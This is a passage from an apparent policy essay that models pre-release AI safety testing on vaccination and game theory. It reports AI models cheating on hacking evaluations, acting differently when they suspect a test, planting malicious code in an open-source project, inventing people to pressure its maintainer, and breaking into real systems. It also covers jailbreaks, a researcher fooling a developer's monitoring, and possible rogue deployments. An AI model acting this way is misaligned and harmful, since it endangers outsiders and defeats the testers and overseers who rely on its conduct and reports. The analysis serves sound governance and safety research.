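Using several different models would limit this danger. If the model with the missed flaw ran only a fifth of the agents, and the agents mixed evenly, R would be 0.8 and the behaviour would die out. This works only if the other models don't share the flaw. About 5 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behaviour was not confined to the research model. However, unlike a vaccination campaign, a developer that finds a flaw can update every copy it controls at once.

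A shared flaw can also make many AI systems fail at once without any contagion. Wang and Saxena simulated a stock market in which 400 agents traded the way a real language model does. When a fake headline appeared, every agent sold its whole holding, and the market crashed in every run. The agents were reacting to the headline, not to each other, so vaccinating some of them against the flaw would not have protected the rest.

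In another simulation, there was no fake news, but the agents sold whenever prices fell. Each sale could lower the price and prompt further sales, which deepened a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. The agents did affect each other through the price, although they never exchanged a message. An agent that didn't sell would have helped the others, because it wouldn't have prompted further sales. A regulator would need to know which kind of failure it was dealing with before relying on a coverage target.

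### Traits passed on through training

Agents might also acquire unsafe behaviour through training, because developers sometimes train one model on another's output. If the first model tends to cheat, its output may contain examples of cheating, and the second model may learn to do the same. This resembles an infection passing from parent to child more than one passing between neighbours.

The formula R = k × p can also describe this route, where k is the number of models trained on the first model's output and p is the chance that each one picks up the trait and passes it on. If a model's output helps to train three others and p is 50 per cent, R is 1.5. But an average is a poor guide to so few cases, because there is still a one in eight chance that the chain ends with none of the three passing the trait on.

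The two routes call for different defences. Messages can spread between agents in minutes. Training a new model takes much longer, which would give testers more time to intervene. But isolating agents from each other would not stop a new model from inheriting a harmful trait, and every copy of that model would have the trait from the start.

There is little evidence for this second route. The closest example is the use of message boards at OpenAI, where training in May seems to have strengthened a habit that appeared again in July. But the model was learning from rewards for its own behaviour, not from another model's output. METR's investigators did not examine whether the research model's output would have helped to train public models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running that model and others derived from it, which would have been a sensible precaution if the derived models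 could have the same habits.

If traits do pass between models in this way, a test just before release may come too late to stop them from spreading. A developer can use a model's output to train new models long before it releases the first one, which it may never do. A later test could still find the trait in a new model if the testers knew to look for it. Testing the first model before its output is used for training would protect every model trained on that output.

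## How much protection a test gives

A vaccine changes the person who receives it, but a safety test only produces information about a model and leaves it as dangerous as before. Testing makes people safer only if the test reveals the danger, the developer acts on the finding, and the remedy still works once the public is using the model. The effectiveness of testing is the product of these three probabilities.

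Suppose a test has a 70 per cent chance of revealing a danger, the developer has a 70 per cent chance of acting on it, and the remedy has an 80 per cent chance of holding. Then

E = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.39.

If the harm doesn't spread, testing every model would remove about 39 per cent of it. If it does spread, testing every model would stop it only if E exceeds 1 − 1/R0, which requires an R0 below about 1.6. Zhang and colleagues projected an R0 of 1.6 to 2.4 for a self-copying instruction, even when operators cleaned up half of the affected agents each cycle.

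These inputs are guesses, since nobody appears to have measured any of the three chances. The table shows how much depends on them.

| Test reveals the danger | Developer acts | Remedy holds | E | Highest R0 that universal testing could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 3.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 7.0 |

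A test that catches every flaw can do less good than one that misses some, if developers act on its findings less often. The R0 limits assume that agents mix evenly and come from many separately tested models. If the agents are copies of one model, they all share any flaw the test missed.

### What a test can miss

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled the first of the three chances. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that a test never finds a model more dangerous than it is. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but not too high. Let r be the sensitivity of the tests, meaning the rate at which they pick up danger per unit of the scale. If r is constant, the chance of noticing that a model at level y has passed a threshold y* is

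1 − e^(−r(y − y*)).

With r = 1, testers have a 63 per cent chance of catching a model that is one unit past the threshold and a 70 per cent chance at 1.2 units. A model that has just crossed the threshold will almost certainly pass. Doubling the sensitivity halves the distance past the threshold at which testers have a given chance of catching a model. Bova and colleagues attribute poor detection to uncertainty about how fast abilities grow and to competition between developers.

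Testers are already running out of tasks hard enough for the most capable models. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without writing harder tasks. Relying partly on evidence from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

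METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran only a few tests of its own. Most of its evidence came from the developer, Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary. Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that testing windows are short and access is limited because testers depend on companies' goodwill.

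Reviewing a developer's own assessment is even less direct. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the reassurance will weaken as models improve, even if nothing else changes.

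### Models that recognise the test

A model can also distort the result by cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on hacking challenges, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so testers have to read through the records of each run, and a short testing window may not leave enough time for that.

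Cheating usually leaves traces, but a model may behave well just for a test without leaving any. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring a change in behaviour, by looking for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the audit found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

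In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to plant malicious code on people who had nothing to do with the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Anthropic's later models did so far less often, with rates of 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 had considered this in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising the test.

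A regulator that turned the study's other scores into a pass or a fail could also be wrong, in either direction. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but in its written reasoning it mainly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm an attack would do, so a more capable model with the same attitude might score worse. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its score of 32 per cent could overstate what it would do to real people.

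### Whether the developer acts

Evidence on the second chance is mostly anecdotal. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes what happens when outsiders report jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. In his experience, companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for a fix and don't guarantee they will act. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

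A developer may even have a reason not to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a risk could help victims prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that outside pressure affects what developers do. After the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks, Anthropic opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks that anyone can use without signing a confidentiality agreement. Its programme for biological and chemical weapons, where the stakes are at least as high, still requires such an agreement.

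Both authors work in AI safety and want a better reporting system, and their examples are not a random sample of findings. Some developers do respond to bad results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made in the month after it disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. But those incidents were already public, and a developer has less to lose by ignoring a confidential finding. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff found agents using an internal server as a message board and let the test continue.

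A developer that has promised to act at a set threshold can still disagree with outside reviewers about whether its model has reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had extensive non-public data for this review. A law that required only testing would let the developer settle such disagreements.

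### Whether the remedy lasts

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. But people keep finding new ones. One of the two took part in research that combined simple, already public techniques and found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks in two of four frontier models that worked across many kinds of harmful request. So even if developers fix every known weakness during testing, a model can still give dangerous help a week later.

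A developer could also monitor a risky model after release, typically by having another AI system review its actions and written reasoning. This monitoring may be becoming less effective. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehaviour have declined in the frontier models AISI tests before release, some faster than the researchers expected.

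Updates to a model after testing can weaken the test's protection, much as immunity wanes after vaccination. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) notes that even a flawless test before release "captures only a single moment in a system's life". Suppose a developer releases two updates between tests, and each has a one in five chance of undoing the remedy. E then falls from 0.39 to 0.31 after the first update and to 0.25 after the second. At that point, universal testing could stop spread only if R0 is below about 1.3.

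Developers sometimes release an update without a test that an earlier version had. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. METR did assess the model, but only for its ability to do AI research. AISI's later simulations gave no sign that Mythos 5.1 was worse than Mythos 5, and it may well have been better. Unlike waning immunity, an update can raise or lower the risk, and nobody knows which until someone tests the new version.

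Doctors use boosters to counter waning immunity. METR tried something similar in early 2026, when it assessed the models companies were then using internally instead of waiting for a release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company is a much more promising way to judge misalignment risk than assessing each model at its public release.

### Harm done during testing

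Like vaccines, tests have side effects. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a trial in July 2026 in which it set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access and had the developers' cyber safeguards turned off to measure what a capable attacker could achieve. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

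Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the model's 43 runs were affected, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

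AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of resulting harm. It attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task and its own set-up. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without leaving the permitted area, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

Four other incidents took place in tests built by a company that worked with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models were told they had no internet access when they did, and the models broke into real systems. A search of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three of the incidents, which suggests they were rare. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, so this kind of side effect can go unnoticed for months.

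A vaccine's side effects fall mostly on the person vaccinated, who gets some protection in return, but a badly contained test endangers strangers who never agreed to it, such as the maintainer of an open-source project. So if the law requires developers to submit their models for testing, it must also require testers to contain them.

Containment can make a test less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. AISI has chosen to restrict and monitor that access instead of giving it by default. It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could not resume most of its work until around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For about two months, one accident reduced how much testing every developer could get from the institute.

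The incident also exposed a weakness in the common practice of testing a model only by questioning it, which would have made Mythos 5 look much safer than it was. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's notes to indicate that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

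### How one model's test can protect others

A finding about one model can help developers repair others, whereas vaccinating one person does not make anyone else immune. After the July incident, AISI looked for the same failing elsewhere. In its simulations, six of the eight models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. If AISI had told only Anthropic about its original finding, OpenAI would have had less reason to look for the problem in its own models.

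When CAISI and AISI worked together on red-teaming, in which people try to make models misbehave, some attacks worked on models from several developers. Attacks that defeated the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, while the reverse was less common. A successful attack on a well-defended model is therefore especially valuable for other developers to know about, but that model's developer may be the most reluctant to publicise it.

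Sharing the results can greatly increase a test's value. Suppose five developers' models have the same flaw, and testing any one of them has a 70 per cent chance of revealing it. As before, a developer that knows about the flaw has a 56 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.8) of acting and applying a remedy that holds.

| Models tested | Models repaired on average if each result stays private | Models repaired on average if all developers see the results |
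|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.79 |

One test with a shared result does as much good as five private ones. This is true even for a flaw that doesn't spread between models, so the argument for sharing results doesn't depend on contagion. Sharing also protects untested models, which is the closest thing to herd immunity when harm doesn't spread. But there is no threshold to reach, and the first test brings most of the benefit.

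The table assumes that the tests miss flaws independently. If every tester used the same method and missed the same flaws, five shared tests would lead to no more repairs than one. Common methods make results easier to compare, but testers would catch more flaws if their methods varied somewhat. Sharing results helps only when other models have the same flaw and their developers act on what they learn.

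OpenAI and Anthropic ran an early experiment in this kind of openness in 2025. Each company tested the safety of models the other had already released, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure. Almost all the models from both companies were too ready to agree with users. The exercise showed that rivals could inspect each other's models, but it came too late to affect their release.

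The testing for METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, went further than earlier shared testing. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its monitoring with modest effort. METR says its broad and deep access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier work had needed.

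Confidentiality agreements often prevent people from sharing findings this way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's reward programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, and that the confidentiality terms of OpenAI's programme cover all findings. It is unclear whether a participant who discovers that the same jailbreak works on another company's model may tell that company.

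Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers before developers could block it. In software security, a coordination centre called CERT/CC has passed reports of flaws to the affected companies since 1988. The companies get a limited time to fix the flaws before anyone publishes the details. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process, though developers can still ignore the reports.

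## How one developer's participation changes another's choice

A developer's decision to accept testing may depend on who else has accepted it. In the vaccination game, each vaccinated person gives others less reason to get vaccinated, so voluntary uptake stops short of the herd-immunity threshold. With some other kinds of protection, each participant gives the others more reason to join. Coverage then has a second kind of threshold, past which the rest join voluntarily. This threshold comes from incentives rather than from how an infection spreads.

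### Two airlines and a bomb

Kunreuther and Heal (2002) worked out this pattern in *Interdependent Security* for airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it usually has no time to screen bags that arrive from other airlines. In a more general treatment, also titled *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) give the example of Pan Am flight 103, which exploded over Lockerbie in 1988. By their account, terrorists checked in the bomb in Malta, and it travelled through Frankfurt and London without anyone inspecting it.

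Suppose that screening costs c. An airline that does not screen has a chance p of losing L to a bomb in its own passengers' bags. A rival that does not screen has a chance q of passing on a bomb, which would also cost L. The airline can suffer the loss only once, since a second bomb adds little to the destruction of a plane. Its expected costs are:

| | Rival screens | Rival does not screen |
|---|---|---|
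| Airline screens | c | c + qL |
| Airline does not screen | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

If the rival screens, the airline should screen when c is below pL. If the rival does not, the airline should screen only when c + qL is less than pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to

c < pL(1 − q).

This condition is stricter because screening is wasted whenever the rival's bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway.

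With p = 0.2, L = 100 and q = 0.4, the two limits are 20 and 12. When screening costs more than 20, both airlines may still gain if both screen, because each expects to lose 52 if neither does.

| Cost of screening | What each airline chooses | Best outcome for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12 | Screens, whatever the rival does | Both screen |
| 12 to 20 | Screens only if the rival does | Both screen |
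| 20 to 52 | Never screens | Both screen |
| Above 52 | Never screens | Neither screens |

If screening costs 15, there are two stable outcomes. If both airlines screen, each pays 15 and neither wants to stop. If neither screens, each expects to lose 52, but neither wants to start alone because that would raise its expected cost to 55. A tax of slightly more than 3 on airlines that don't screen would get both to start, and the government could then abolish it. If screening costs 25, the airlines are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each prefers not to screen whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both screened. A law requiring screening would have to stay in force, because either airline would stop if it lapsed.

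Vaccination differs because a perfect vaccine protects its recipient from infection by anyone else. An airline that screens transferred bags as well as its own is similarly protected from other airlines' lapses. For years El Al was the only airline that did this, and it would have gained less from screening if other airlines had become more careful.

### Why binding a few may be enough

Heal and Kunreuther define a critical coalition as a group whose decision to invest in protection leads everyone outside it to do the same. Their example has three airlines, and a bomb would cost any of them 1,000. Airline 3 is the most dangerous to the others because it has a 30 per cent chance of passing a bomb to each of them, compared with 10 per cent for airlines 1 and 2. Screening costs 200 for airline 3 and 85 for each of the others.

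If nobody else screens, screening is worth 63 to airline 1 or 2 and 162 to airline 3. That is less than it costs them, so none of them screens. Airlines 1 and 2 then each expect to lose 433, and airline 3 expects to lose 352. If a regulator makes airline 3 screen, screening becomes worth at least 90 to each of the others, which is more than it costs them, so both start. All three airlines end up better off, including airline 3. Airlines 1 and 2 could have paid airline 3 to screen and still come out ahead.

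In this example, airline 3 alone is a critical coalition, but once the other two screen, screening saves it exactly the 200 that it costs. If screening cost airline 3 even slightly more, the regulator would have to keep the rule for that airline permanently, though it would not need one for the other two.

The smallest critical coalition consists of the firms whose failures do the most harm to the other firms. These need not be the largest firms or the ones that can protect themselves most cheaply. Heal and Kunreuther also prove that this coalition is the cheapest group for a government to persuade with payments.

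An AI disaster could hurt every developer at once, for example if it led governments to restrict the whole industry, whereas a bomb in a bag hits one plane. Kunreuther and Heal describe a similar case in computer networks, where one unprotected machine can compromise all the others. With m unprotected rivals, protection is worth pL(1 − q)^m. With the same numbers as before, that is 20 with no unprotected rivals, 12 with one, 7.2 with two and 2.6 with four.

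Suppose five identical developers face these odds and a test costs 10. None will test alone. If the law requires two of them to test, each of the other three still has two untested rivals, so a test is worth only 7.2 to it. If the law requires three to test, each of the other two has only one untested rival, so a test is worth 12 and both choose to test. Three of the five therefore form a critical coalition. Without the law, the other four could keep testing even if one developer always refused, but if two refused, the other three would stop as well. A voluntary scheme among American developers could collapse in this way if enough foreign developers stayed out.

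### Does one developer's disaster hurt the others?

The most obvious counterpart to the transferred bomb is damage to the whole industry's reputation. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would cause such damage, and that this gives developers a collective action problem.

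However, it probably does little to make developers follow each other. In the airline example, an unprotected rival had a 40 per cent chance of causing a loss. Suppose instead that each untested developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that any disaster ruins all five developers. A test is then worth 92 per cent as much to a developer when no rival has tested as when all of them have. Its rivals' choices would change its decision only if the test cost between 92 and 100 per cent of what it is worth when they have all tested. The effect shrinks as disasters become rarer, so it is weakest for the rare catastrophes that testing is mainly meant to prevent.

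The effect also requires that a second disaster add less harm than the first. In Heal and Kunreuther's model, if losses simply add up, protection is worth the same whatever the others do, and no critical coalition exists. A disaster that shut down the industry would meet this requirement, but a series of smaller scandals that each drove away some of every developer's customers would not.

Deliberate misuse gives developers a stronger reason to test when others do. Heal and Kunreuther note that terrorists tend to avoid well-protected airlines, so the danger to the remaining airlines grows as others invest in security. If an attacker picks at random among ten untested models, each has a one in ten chance of being used. If nine developers test their models and the attacker avoids those, the attacker will use the tenth. That risk would persuade the tenth developer only if it expected to pay for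 the harm through lawsuits or lost business. An untested open-weight model from another country would weaken the pressure, since the attacker could use it instead.

### Clauses that let safeguards fall

Some developers' own rules take their rivals' behaviour into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines the safety frameworks in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published one, and at least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

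Anthropic's May 2025 framework stated that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because the extra risk Anthropic added would be small. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's April 2025 version had more conditions. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the situation, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework was less explicit, but stated that some safeguards would benefit society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

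These clauses link the developers' choices directly, because one company's weak safeguards become a reason for another to weaken its own. Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could start a race to the bottom, and they also describe a slower decline in which each company makes a small reduction that looks harmless by itself. The clauses they quote contain no matching promise to strengthen safeguards when a rival does, so they could tip the industry only towards less protection.

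The reasoning behind the clauses is strongest for weakest-link harm. Even there, Williams and colleagues point out that it holds only if an attacker knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both models together. They consider the last condition unlikely. The reasoning fails for accidents, because harm grows with the number of people using a risky model. A company would also have to judge a competitor's abilities and safeguards from outside, though developers struggle to assess even their own.

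The clauses show that several leading developers wanted the option to lower their protection because of a rival, which is hard to explain if they thought their rivals' choices were irrelevant to their own. They don't show that any company has done so. They also concern safeguards in general, and may have changed since October 2025.

### Racing and free riding

Testing takes time, and a developer that waits while its rivals release their models may lose customers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. The statement is about the pace of AI development, but the same pressure applies to a developer that spends a month on testing.

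A race makes testing more expensive whatever the rival does. Suppose a test costs 5 in staff time and computing, and a developer that skips it while its rival tests takes 12 in sales from the rival. A developer that tests then loses 12 in sales if the rival skips, and gives up the chance to gain 12 if the rival tests, so the effective cost of testing is 17 either way. With the same values of p, L and q as in the two-airline example, developers would test voluntarily at a cost of 5, but at 17 each would test only if the other did. If the sales at stake were 20, the effective cost would be 25 and neither would test, whatever the other did.

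A law requiring both developers to test for the same length of time would bring the cost back down to 5, because neither could overtake the other by skipping tests. So a developer that refuses to test alone can sincerely want a law that requires testing, and its refusal is poor evidence of what a mandate would cost it.

Free riding is more of a problem when developers share their results. Heal and Kunreuther find that companies have less reason to pay for research if they can learn from what others discover. In the last section's example, a test had a 70 per cent chance of revealing a flaw common to several models. If finding the flaw is worth 10 to a developer, a test is worth 7 when nobody else tests. When one rival tests and shares the result, a second test helps only if the first one missed the flaw, so it is worth 2.1. If a test costs 4, two developers who keep their results private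 will both test, but if they share results, one will test and the other will wait for the result.

Sharing results makes each test more valuable to society but gives developers less reason to run their own tests. A mandate removes this conflict because developers have to test even if they could learn from another developer's results. The conflict is milder for flaws that only one model has, since no rival's test would reveal them.

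Competition can also push companies towards safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "Race to the Top". When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

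This is a plausible way for one company's participation to bring in others, and it doesn't depend on a disaster being likely. But the evidence comes from Amodei, who heads a company that benefits from its reputation for safety. Recruits can reward only what they can see, so the mechanism should spread test announcements more easily than thorough testing. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

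### Pledges with penalties

If only some developers want to take part, a government could make safety commitments voluntary but punish developers that break them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares this approach with penalties for all unsafe development.

In the model, two developers race for a large prize. Safe work is slower and costs more, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained. The developers belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy whoever is doing better. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster. Above 78 per cent, developers choose safety without any rules. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would be better off if everybody worked safely, but they tend to work unsafely. Below 33 per cent, unsafe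 work is better for everyone in the model, because the gain in speed outweighs the losses.

Penalizing all unsafe work by slowing the offender down can improve the middle case but discourages fast work in the low-risk case. The alternative is a pledge that takes effect only if both developers make it, with the penalty applied only to developers that break it. Han and colleagues found that pledges kept fast work common when the risk was low, and made unsafe work less common than general penalties did across much of the middle range. With pledges, a regulator would not have to know the level of risk in advance, which is an advantage with a new technology.

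In the middle case, a developer gains no lead by refusing to pledge, because developers that keep their pledges work safely only when competing with others that have pledged. Against anyone else, they work unsafely too. This resembles the clauses in companies' safety frameworks, except that the companies decide for themselves when a rival has fallen short. The system therefore depends on the threat of more unsafe work.

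That threat would be much less acceptable if the model included harm to people outside the race. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it, so a 30 per cent chance of disaster can seem worth taking. If each disaster also did outsiders harm worth ten times the prize, unsafe work would be better overall only when the chance of disaster was below about 3 per cent. The model also assumes that developers can tell when someone breaks a pledge. When punishing a violator also hurts the punisher, some players pledge and then cheat. The result therefore supports attaching penalties to commitments such as those companies made at the White House in September 2026, but it is weak evidence against a mandate for models that could cause a catastrophe.

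### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

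Anthropic's delay is evidence against the bleakest version of the racing argument, in which developers care only about winning and none would slow down alone. The strength of that evidence depends on how much Anthropic gave up. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic has paused one training run, but its research continues.

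The two assessments measure different things. A company could lose six weeks of sales from its next model even if the pause hardly delayed dangerous abilities. But if research went on almost as before, Anthropic fell behind its rivals by less than six weeks suggests. Outsiders also can't easily check how much it gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished training one generation of models and reached a natural break. If rivals suspect the same, they will have less reason to pause too.

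Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones, and proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from Lifland's group to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and gets 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. Developers would continue their research during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

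A company can wait briefly on its own without falling far behind, and rivals could do the same. A longer wait would achieve more but would set a company back further in a close race, and Amodei wants the law to impose it on everyone. This fits the two-airline example, which suggests that precautions can spread voluntarily when they put a company at little disadvantage, but that more burdensome ones require a rule that binds every company. It is too early to know whether any rival will follow Anthropic's example.

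### Agreements that wait for enough members

Treaties often deal with the fear of going first through a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty binds no one until enough countries have ratified it. The economist Scott Barrett analysed such clauses in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, needed ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

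In the example of five developers, a testing agreement could take effect once three had signed. Signing would then be safe, because no signatory would have to test with fewer than two others. Once three had signed, the other two would want to join. Requiring all five signatures would be riskier, since any one developer could block the agreement. Requiring only two would leave both signatories paying more for their tests than they gained from them.

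A minimum-participation clause is less useful in a prisoner's dilemma, where developers outside the agreement would rather stay out no matter how many others have joined. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. Barrett argued that this changed countries' incentives, because staying out became more costly as membership grew. Large customers could have a similar effect on AI developers by refusing to buy untested models.

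Developers that tried to organise such pressure themselves could break antitrust law. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and allow members to refuse transfers from airlines that do not. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements to refuse to deal with another company. An agreement that no developer will release a model until it has spent a month in testing could also look like a restriction on supply. Acting for the sake of safety is not necessarily a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

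Exchanging test results carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on release dates. In 2014, US antitrust authorities said that companies could share information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns if the sharing was properly designed, and information about dangerous flaws in AI models is similar. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic did not delay any release. The legal risk grows as joint testing becomes more like a condition for release, with shared deadlines and consequences for companies that stay out.

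A legal duty to test avoids the antitrust problem, because developers that obey a statute have not made an agreement with each other. Legislators could instead exempt joint testing from antitrust law and leave participation voluntary. That would be enough if each developer would test as long as the others did, but it would change little if each would rather skip testing whatever its rivals do.

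## Who takes part now, and under what obligation

As of December 2026, no American law requires developers to let outsiders test a model before release, but the country's leading developers have agreed to allow it. According to Premise 3 of the vaccination argument, coverage will be too low if taking part is voluntary. Whether coverage is too low so far depends on what counts as taking part and on which developers, models or people are included in the total.

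### Five agreements with CAISI

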